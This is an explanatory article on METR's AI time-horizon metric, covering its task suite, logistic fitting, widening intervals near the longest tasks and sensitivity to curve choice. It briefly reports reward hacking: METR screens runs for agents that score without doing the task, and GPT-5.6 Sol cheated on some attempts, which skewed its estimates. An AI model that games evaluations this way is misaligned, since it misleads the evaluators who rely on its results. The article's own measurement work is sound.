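# How far AI time-horizon estimates depend on the task suite, and where they stop being reliable

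## What does a 50% time horizon measure, and how is it calculated?

The 50% time horizon measures an AI agent's ability as a length of human working time. It is the human completion time at which the agent should succeed on half of its attempts, according to a curve fitted to its successes and failures on a set of test tasks. An AI agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that lets the model run commands and work through a problem over many steps. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about one hour. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for potentially dangerous abilities, introduced the metric in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method in its revised form.

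METR has kept measuring new models since then, but doing so has become harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

The metric was designed to address a problem with ordinary benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which researchers count a system's successes. Models do badly when a benchmark is new and almost perfectly a few years later, and a score on one benchmark is a poor guide to a score on another. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the paper, explained that the team wanted a single vertical axis for many years of progress. Human time provides one, because tasks that take a person three seconds or eight hours can be placed on the same scale.

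The time a task takes a human is not quite the same as its difficulty in the everyday sense. Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Either may take a couple of minutes for someone who can do it, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein accepted the point and said that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models already answer questions that very few people can answer, yet they still fail at longer, more mundane tasks. Rein suggested that factoring out expertise leaves something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called this speculative and hard to pin down.

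### The tasks and the people who time them

The calculation starts from a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that every agent attempts. Kwa and colleagues took the original suite's 170 tasks from three sources.

Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) is a set of 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Some are multiple choice, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password or deciding which team in a company should look into an alert. Others ask for one missing word of code or the answer to a small sum. The researchers wrote SWAA because older models fail at nearly all longer tasks. GPT-3 solved none of them, and GPT-3.5 solved about 1%. To avoid favouring any model, the researchers wrote 71 tasks without running a model on them, then dropped those that more than one person got wrong.

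Most of the suite is the Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST), 97 tasks in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning that range from 1 minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench adds seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, each with a human time of eight hours.

| Human time | Source | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | SWAA | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
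| 1 minute | HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | HCAST | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | HCAST | Infer from examples how to convert a data file, and write the script |
| 8 hours | HCAST | Speed up a trading simulation, aiming for a factor of 30, with custom graphics-card code |
| 8 hours | RE-Bench | Repair a language model with scrambled word embeddings |

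SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes, so few tasks inform estimates of horizons between those lengths. In January 2026, METR updated the suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

Next, METR times people attempting the tasks. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the person making it is a baseliner. For the longer tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents, and on HCAST they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 2 hours, the human time for the task is 60 minutes, where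 an ordinary average would give 75. According to Rein, METR uses the geometric mean because some people take much longer than others, and the slowest should not dominate the estimate.

Not every task was timed this way. RE-Bench baseliners worked to a fixed eight-hour limit, so all seven tasks are assigned that length. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds to tens of seconds, which is too much overhead for a two-second task. The researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks themselves, and even the measured times are noisy.

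### From attempts to a curve

The agent then attempts each task several times in the same environment as the baseliners. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task. METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives six runs per task, or roughly 1,000 per agent. Before the main runs, METR's staff try the model on a separate development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures.

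The researchers then score each run as a pass or a fail, which is easy for the many tasks with one right answer. Where a task yields a score between 0 and 1, they set a threshold that represents human performance. On HCAST this is the target score that the baseliners were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. When Kwa and colleagues used the fractional scores directly instead, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out at nearly two hours, about double their main estimate. They think this overstates the horizons of recent models, because on most tasks it is easier to average a score of one half than to match human performance on half of the attempts.

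METR's staff also check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task as intended. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to re-score them.

At this stage the data on an agent amount to a cloud of points, one per task, with human time along the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale and the share of successful attempts up the vertical axis. Success tends to fall from left to right. METR fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to these points:

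success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln horizon − ln human time)))

- *success* is the predicted probability that the agent passes a given task;
- *human time* is the length METR has assigned to that task;
- *horizon* is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as human time;
- *slope* is a number that fixes how fast success falls as tasks get longer;
- *ln* is the natural logarithm and *exp* its inverse.

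Human time comes from the baseliners. The two unknowns, horizon and slope, are fitted separately for each agent. Logistic regression finds the values that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. When human time equals the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. The fitted horizon is therefore the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

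The formula is easier to handle as odds. The odds of success are the horizon divided by the human time, raised to the power of the slope. Take an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. On a 15-minute task the ratio is 60 / 15 = 4, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. On a 4-hour task the ratio is 60 / 240, the odds are 1 to 4, and it succeeds 20% of the time. Other slopes give a quite different agent with the same horizon:

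| Human time | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% | 6% |

In the middle column, the 80% time horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. The agent should succeed on four in five attempts at tasks that take humans that long. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1 in this formula. The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because both horizons are calculated from the same two numbers. A curve of a different shape could change either horizon.

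The method adapts item response theory, a family of statistical models that examiners use to relate a person's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly. A standard model of this kind estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability together, from the answers alone. METR instead fixes a task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of its human time, and estimates only the agent's parameters. The advantages are that the horizon comes out in minutes or hours and that one agent's horizon does not depend on which other agents METR tested. The disadvantage is that the estimate depends on human time as the measure of difficulty. If a task is quick for people but very hard for models, it enters the fit as a short task, and the agent's failure lowers the estimated horizon.

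HCAST and SWAA contain families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that solves one task in a family will often solve the others. If all tasks counted equally, a large family would pull the curve towards the skill it tests. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√n. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family has four times the weight of a standalone task, instead of the 16 times it would have under equal counting.

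### The interval around a horizon and the line through many

A horizon estimated from 170 tasks would have been different with another 170. To estimate how different, METR computes a bootstrap interval, which uses the existing data in place of other tasks it might have had. METR draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

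These intervals are wide. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model added in December 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 METR note on the metric's limitations, one of the paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He wrote that errors had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were getting worse as the benchmark began to saturate. He saw little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The intervals reflect only random variation in the sampling of tasks and attempts. They treat human completion times as fixed and cannot reveal a bias that all the tasks share.

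The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for models, so a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for models raises all their horizons together. This kind of error shifts the whole series up or down but leaves its slope about the same. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any particular model's horizon.

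The trend is a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the line's slope. The revised paper estimates a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

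The original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, estimated a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested. Rein, tracing the trend back from September 2025, placed the leading models of early 2025 at about an hour. The paper's trend line covered 13 models, starting with GPT-2 from 2019, and showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months. The revised version added OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, above the long-run trend, and acknowledged that growth may have sped up since 2024. By the end of 2025, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was almost six times the March figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

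Announcing the original paper, METR (2025) reported that the models of the day almost always succeeded on tasks that take humans under 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about 4 hours. It put the trend at one to four doublings a year, a looser range than the fitted interval, and argued that the pace matters more than the level. If every horizon were too high by a factor of ten, that would be 3.3 doublings, and at seven months each a given capability would arrive about two years later than forecast. The January 2026 note concedes that SWAA is of lower quality than some other easy benchmarks, but argues that this makes little difference because the trend line is nearly as steep whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds.

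### What the figure does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long an agent can work on its own, as many readers assume. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking up less. An agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour, and a slow agent that runs all night may still have a horizon of minutes. The limitations note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

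A two-hour horizon means that an agent has about even odds on a two-hour task picked at random from the suite. The formula assigns the same probability of success to all tasks that take people the same time, but the agent's actual success rate varies widely from task to task. METR's example is an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task therefore probably helps only if the task is in the mixed group.

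What counts as one task also has to be defined. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault, so later steps make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The human baseliners know their field but not the project, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code may need much less time. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the time horizon does not apply to all two-hour intellectual work, or to whole jobs.

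Even within software, a horizon of X hours does not mean that an AI can be given every task shorter than X. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. According to METR's January 2026 note, the degree of automation also does not double when the horizon does. Even if people have to step in half as often, the agent's failures will probably be more complicated and take more labour to fix. To estimate time saved from a horizon, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and coding by hand on tasks of each length. The author thinks this requires much richer data, such as usage logs or screen recordings.

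## Why do estimates become unreliable near the longest tasks?

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the task suite contains tasks that the model mostly completes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. The successes put a lower limit on the horizon and the failures put an upper limit on it. As models improve, they fail fewer of the longest tasks, so the upper limit becomes less certain while the lower limit remains well supported. The suite ceiling is the region near the longest tasks where the model fails too few tasks to put an upper limit on its horizon.

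If a model passed every attempt at every task, the estimate of its time horizon would grow without limit, because a longer horizon would always make those passes more probable and there would be no failures to count against it. Real models do fail some attempts, but the fewer they fail, the harder it is to tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60. Estimates also become unreliable at the short end, for models that fail almost every attempt.

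The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, compares this with the saturation of ordinary benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 90%, and about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, so the test clearly no longer separates them. METR's metric has no top score to make saturation obvious. Instead, when a model starts solving the hardest tasks, its estimate can jump and its confidence interval widens. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact.

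### What the suite contains at the top

METR used the TH1.1 suite, which has 228 tasks in about 80 families, for its published estimates from January 2026. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five take people at least 16 hours, and none takes more than 30. One of the longest, according to Lee, is to write a control algorithm that makes a four-wheeled robot follow curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and concluded that it had to build much longer ones.

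The human completion times for the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, and the longest estimates are probably too high.

Whether this coverage is enough depends on the model, because the slope of the logistic curve differs between models. The slopes here are calculated from published horizons. The odds of success at the 80% horizon are 4 to 1, so the slope equals ln 4 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, so its slope is about 1. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had horizons of about 12 hours and about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 10.3, so its slope is about 0.6.

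| Human time | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 66% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 56% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 46% |
| 30 hours | 3% | 37% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is expected to fail nearly every attempt at the 31 long tasks, and the suite has dozens of tasks shorter than its horizon and dozens longer. If its true horizon were 10 hours, it would have passed many tasks that it failed. Opus 4.6 is expected to pass even the longest task in the suite more than a third of the time, so the suite has no tasks hard enough to put a firm upper bound on its horizon.

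The fitted curve also gives the task length at which a model's predicted success falls to 20%. Because the logistic curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, this length is as far above the 50% horizon on that scale as the 80% horizon is below it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is just under 4 hours, well within the suite's range. For Opus 4.6 it is about 120 hours, or three working weeks, four times the length of METR's longest task. Both lengths come from fitted curves, and nobody has checked how Opus 4.6 performs on a 120-hour task.

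A shallow slope also means that large changes in the horizon produce only small changes in success. With a slope of 1, doubling the horizon raises predicted success on a task at the old horizon from 50% to 67%, but with a slope of 0.6 it rises only to 60%. So to tell a 12-hour model from a 24-hour one, METR must detect a difference of about 10 percentage points on its long tasks. If each of the 31 long tasks were passed or failed with even odds, chance alone would typically move the average by about 9 points either way. This calculation is rough because the fit also uses the shorter tasks and weights the families, but it suggests that 31 tasks are too few to distinguish the two models reliably.

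### Widening intervals and the 16-hour notice

The published confidence intervals follow the same pattern. The first three rows of the table below use METR's January 2026 figures, which predate a March correction that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The last row is for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and treats METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 hours. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

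| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 5 to 66 h | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

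The lower end of the interval stays at roughly half the estimate for all of these models, because each passes plenty of shorter tasks. The upper end, however, moves away from the estimate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the interval is about as wide above the estimate as below it, while for Opus 4.6 the upper end is more than five times the estimate.

METR's change of suite provides a more direct test because METR measured the same model with different numbers of long tasks. On the original suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate. On TH1.1, which had 31 such tasks, it was 2.3 times. The estimate rose by only 11%.

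The upper end of the 95% interval moves so far because each bootstrap round leaves out some of the roughly 80 task families. If most of a model's failures on the longest tasks come from three families, the chance that 80 random draws miss all three is (1 − 3/80)^80, or about 5%. Those rounds include few failures on long tasks, so the refitted horizon rises sharply. The upper end of the interval is the cutoff for the highest 2.5% of rounds, so an event that occurs in 5% of rounds is frequent enough to set it.

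Resampling cannot add tasks that METR never built. The upper bound of the interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task. That bound comes from extending the logistic curve beyond the data, and a different curve would give a different bound. Such an interval could be too narrow or too wide.

The interval around Mythos Preview's time horizon is narrower than that of Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview is the stronger model. Its 80% horizon of about three hours implies a slope of about 0.8 if its 50% horizon is 16 hours. On a steeper curve, the same uncertainty about success rates produces less uncertainty about task length. The interval's upper end is still well beyond 30 hours, so the narrower interval is weak evidence that METR measured this model better.

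On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its page of current figures, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The threshold fits the suite's coverage, since only five tasks are that long. Estimates below 16 hours can also be imprecise. Opus 4.6's estimate is 12 hours, but its horizon could plausibly be as short as five hours or as long as several working days.

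In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the leading 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. They put the chance that METR would still be reporting a comparable metric at only around 60%, which the person who ran the poll attributed to a shortage of tasks longer than eight hours.

### How few tasks decide a result

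Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee in an interview how sensitive the estimate for Opus 4.6 had become. METR had measured about 14.5 hours, and Becker thought that adding or removing one task might have given something like eight or 20 hours instead. (The 14.5 hours appear to predate the March correction, which brought the figure down to about 12.)

The most detailed example comes from recalculating horizons without METR's public tasks. Most of the suite is private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the tasks, even by accident. About 15% is public: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR recalculated every model's horizon using only the private tasks. For most models the 50% horizon moved by 5% to 10% in either direction, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to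 7 hours 11 minutes.

To find the cause, METR compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not solved on every attempt.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning on a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: Rust programming contests | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: a small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing scrambled word embeddings | 50% | 100% |
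| HCAST: a symbolic regression problem | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: a local research question | 0% | 0% |

Average success on the four RE-Bench tasks rose from 25% to about 97%. Each counts as an eight-hour task, and the suite has few tasks that long, so this improvement affects the curve more than it would at shorter lengths.

METR thinks Opus 4.6's scores on the RE-Bench tasks are legitimate, and not a result of the model having seen the tasks in training, because it also does particularly well on other optimisation problems, where the goal is to make a measured quantity as high as possible. Anthropic told METR that it did not train on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. If METR is right, Opus 4.6 is strong at a kind of work that makes up five of the 31 long tasks, and the 12-hour figure partly reflects how many such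 tasks METR happened to include.

METR also considers it reasonable to use only the private tasks, which makes the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 look smaller. The Opus 4.6 estimate is more than twice the January estimate for Opus 4.5 on the full suite, but only about a third higher without the public tasks. The comparison is rough because the March correction may have lowered the Opus 4.5 figure too. Both estimates for Opus 4.6 lie inside its interval. METR identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in the metric, larger than any of the statistical choices it examined.

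The small number of long tasks was a concern even before models reached the suite's ceiling. In December 2025, an online critic of METR's chart pointed out that the leading models' horizons had been between one and four hours all year, and that the suite then contained only 14 tasks of that length. The critic's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 points, yet had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the curve. That range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, so a few more successes there would have changed the estimate considerably.

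The critic also worried that a company could raise its models' horizons by training on problems similar to HCAST's, whether or not it cared about METR's chart. HCAST's published descriptions list each task's topic, and many of the tasks in that range involve machine learning or cybersecurity, where developers work hard to improve their models for commercial reasons.

Replies to the critic mostly defended the trend. One reader had already recalculated the horizons without assuming a logistic curve. The reader estimated success rates at closely spaced task lengths, such as one minute and two minutes, by fitting a local straight line to tasks of about each length. A model's confidence set contained every length at which the data could not rule out a 50% success rate, and the median of that set was the model's horizon. The intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, but the overall trend was similar.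 The reader explained that a logistic curve lets distant tasks help locate the 50% point, while a local method uses only nearby ones. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, tried a crude straight-line fit and also found exponential growth, with some very large error bars.

The critic was right that a few tasks can change a single model's estimate by a lot, but the replies give good reason to think that the growth over several years does not depend on the logistic curve. They do less to answer the worry about subject matter, because any curve fitted to the same tasks reflects the same mix of topics. Checking with a local method also helps little near the suite's longest tasks, because such a method needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point. When METR tried a local fit on Opus 4.6 and added random noise to the human times, the fitted success rate sometimes never dropped to 50%, so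 there was no horizon to report.

The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how widely estimates can vary when results on the long tasks are in doubt. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the model had cheated in some attempts, at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. When METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

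The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same set of attempts. Discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The cheating would have made the result less certain on any suite, but with many more long tasks, the undisputed attempts would probably have kept the estimates closer together.

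METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The time horizon, which METR designed to track that trend, contributed little to this judgement.

### Does a higher success rate leave headroom?

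Some readers took the Mythos Preview result to mean that nobody could measure the limits of AI models any longer. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this worry a red herring. He accepted that Mythos Preview had largely solved METR's tasks, but only at a 50% success rate, which he considers arbitrary and low. He says the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success, and more at 95%. He argues that reliability is generative AI's main weakness, so a chart drawn at 50% leaves out what matters most.

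His point about headroom is largely correct for the 80% horizon. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about three hours, and the suite has many tasks shorter and longer than that, including all 31 of the long ones. The 80% horizons also separate the recent models better. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew by a factor of roughly 2.6, from about 1 hour 10 minutes to about 3 hours. At 50%, METR can only report an increase from 12 hours to at least 16, which could be a gain of a third or much more.

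Mythos Preview still fails many of the longest tasks, so Marcus concedes too much when he accepts that it basically solves every task. Its 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is three hours, and the fitted curve gives it about a 37% chance on a 30-hour task. But there are too few of the longest tasks to show how far beyond 16 hours its horizon lies.

Estimates at higher success rates are limited by a shortage of short tasks rather than long ones. Extending the same curve gives Mythos Preview a 95% horizon of about 27 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, which is at the edge of the gap between the SWAA tasks and most of the HCAST ones. METR gives further reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. An accurate one would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to time people on. A broken task would also distort the estimate more, because a model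 at that level may fail only one attempt in a hundred, and a faulty scoring script can easily cause more failures than that. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but has not measured this.

The headroom at 80% is also temporary. Going from three hours to 16 takes about 2.4 doublings, or seven to ten months at the rates METR reported in January 2026 (a doubling every 89 days since 2024 or every 131 days since 2023). METR has already started on the more lasting remedy, and its November 2026 update includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

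Until enough long tasks exist, the 80% horizon is probably better than the 50% horizon for comparing the strongest models, though it measures the task length at which a model is expected to succeed 80% of the time rather than half the time. However, replacing the logistic curve with a reasonable alternative changes recent models' 80% horizons more than their 50% horizons.

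## How much does the answer depend on the curve that is fitted?

For the strongest models, the choice of curve can change the 50% time horizon by about a third and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. In its March 2026 analysis of modelling assumptions, written by Alexander Barry, METR fitted eleven alternatives to its usual curve to the same successes and failures. The estimates changed less for most models than for Claude Opus 4.6, for which the suite has few tasks beyond the horizon to constrain the curve.

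Much of this sensitivity comes from the other end of the suite, where Opus 4.6 fails a few tasks that take people only minutes.

### Why failures on short tasks move a long horizon

Logistic regression fits the horizon and slope by minimizing the total penalty across all attempts. The penalty for each attempt is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual outcome, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing and a confident wrong one adds a lot.

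| Predicted chance of success | Cost of a success | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.9 |

One failure at a predicted 99.9% therefore costs as much as ten failures at 50%.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the odds of success on a one-minute task are 720 to 1, a probability of 99.86%. Real agents are less reliable than that. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these failures can distort the whole fit.

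Suppose an agent with a 12-hour horizon makes 100 attempts at one-minute tasks. If it passes them all, the total log loss is 0.14 for a curve with a slope of 1 and 1.9 for a curve with a slope of 0.6, so the steeper curve fits better. If it fails one, the total is 6.7 for the steeper curve and 5.9 for the shallower one, so the shallower curve fits better.

A shallower curve also has to match the agent's results on longer tasks, so it can raise the 50% horizon while lowering the 80% horizon. Suppose the agent passes 70% of its attempts at four-hour tasks, and the curve has to go through that point. With a slope of 1, the 50% horizon is 9.3 hours and the 80% horizon is 2 hours 20 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the curve changes more slowly on both sides of that point, so the 50% horizon rises to 16.4 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 1 hour 38 minutes.

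The effect on the 50% horizon is reversed for a weak model. Most tasks in the suite are longer than the model's horizon, so the curve has to match low success rates on those tasks. A shallower curve through those rates reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

As a test, METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though no result had been made worse, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The new horizons imply a slope of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the real data.

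Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially when METR altered the short tasks in this way. For weaker models, failures on longer tasks keep the upper part of the curve in place regardless of how they do on short ones. METR also found that leaving out the SWAA tasks changed horizons by less than 10%, which suggests that the most influential failures are on HCAST tasks of a few minutes.

Results on very hard tasks can have a similar side effect. In January, METR (2026) noted that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks around its 20% horizon, the length at which it is expected to succeed 20% of the time. The same two fitted numbers determine both horizons, so extra successes on very long tasks flatten the whole curve, which then reaches 80% at a shorter length. METR suggested that a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, would be better.

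### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's curves were also too shallow because of a mistake in the fitting. The method was supposed to maximise the log-likelihood, which is the total cost described above with its sign reversed. In fact it maximised

C × log-likelihood − slope²

where C was a constant set to 10. The second term is a regularisation penalty. Statisticians add such penalties to keep a fit based on little data from producing extreme values, and a smaller C makes the penalty count for more. Here the penalty pulled every slope towards zero. A steep curve had to fit the results better by enough to make up for its larger penalty, so all the curves came out slightly shallower than the data supported.

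The errors followed the pattern of the worked example. According to METR, the penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak models and had less effect on those in between. It generally lowered 80% horizons. Correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Compared with recent models, earlier models' 50% horizons changed less and their 80% horizons changed more.

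The correction raised C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it too small to matter. The experiment with the short tasks started from the corrected estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the fall to 9 hours is in addition to the fall caused by the correction.

### Other curves for the same data

If failures on easy tasks have too much influence, one way to reduce it is to give every model's curve the same slope. METR did this with a logistic curve, choosing the slope that made all the models' results together as probable as possible. A few failures by one model then have little effect on the slope.

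Another option is to allow for some failures however easy the task. METR multiplied the logistic prediction by 0.995, which gives every attempt at least a 1 in 200 chance of failing. This reliability ceiling limits the log loss from a single failure to 5.3. METR based the 0.995 on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, but said that it had not considered the exact choice carefully. In a variant of this curve, METR also dropped the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent.

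The Cauchy curve is S-shaped like the logistic curve but approaches 100% much more slowly. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, it gives a 95% chance of success on a one-minute task, compared with 99.86% for the logistic curve. A failure on that task therefore adds about 3.0 to the log loss instead of 6.6. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which comes from the statistics of survival times.

Another option is to keep the curve and change how errors count. METR fitted logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares, which minimises the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates. If an agent fails every attempt at a task, the squared gap is at most 1 when the predicted success rate is close to 100%, and 0.25 when it is 50%. A surprising failure therefore counts at most four times as much as one at a 50% prediction, rather than ten times or more.

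The remaining four methods assume no particular formula:

- a local straight-line fit that uses the nearest half of the data at each length;
- a spline that can only fall as tasks get longer;
- a sequence of straight segments with the same restriction;
- a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

The local fit and the rolling average can rise as well as fall, so they may cross 50% more than once or not at all.

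The table shows how some of these choices change the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6. METR published these results with a correction for noise in the human times and reported the percentage change it made. The figures here are approximate because they reverse that correction.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model (METR's method) | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
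| Logistic with reliability ceiling | about 11 h | about 1 h 15 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic, common slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |

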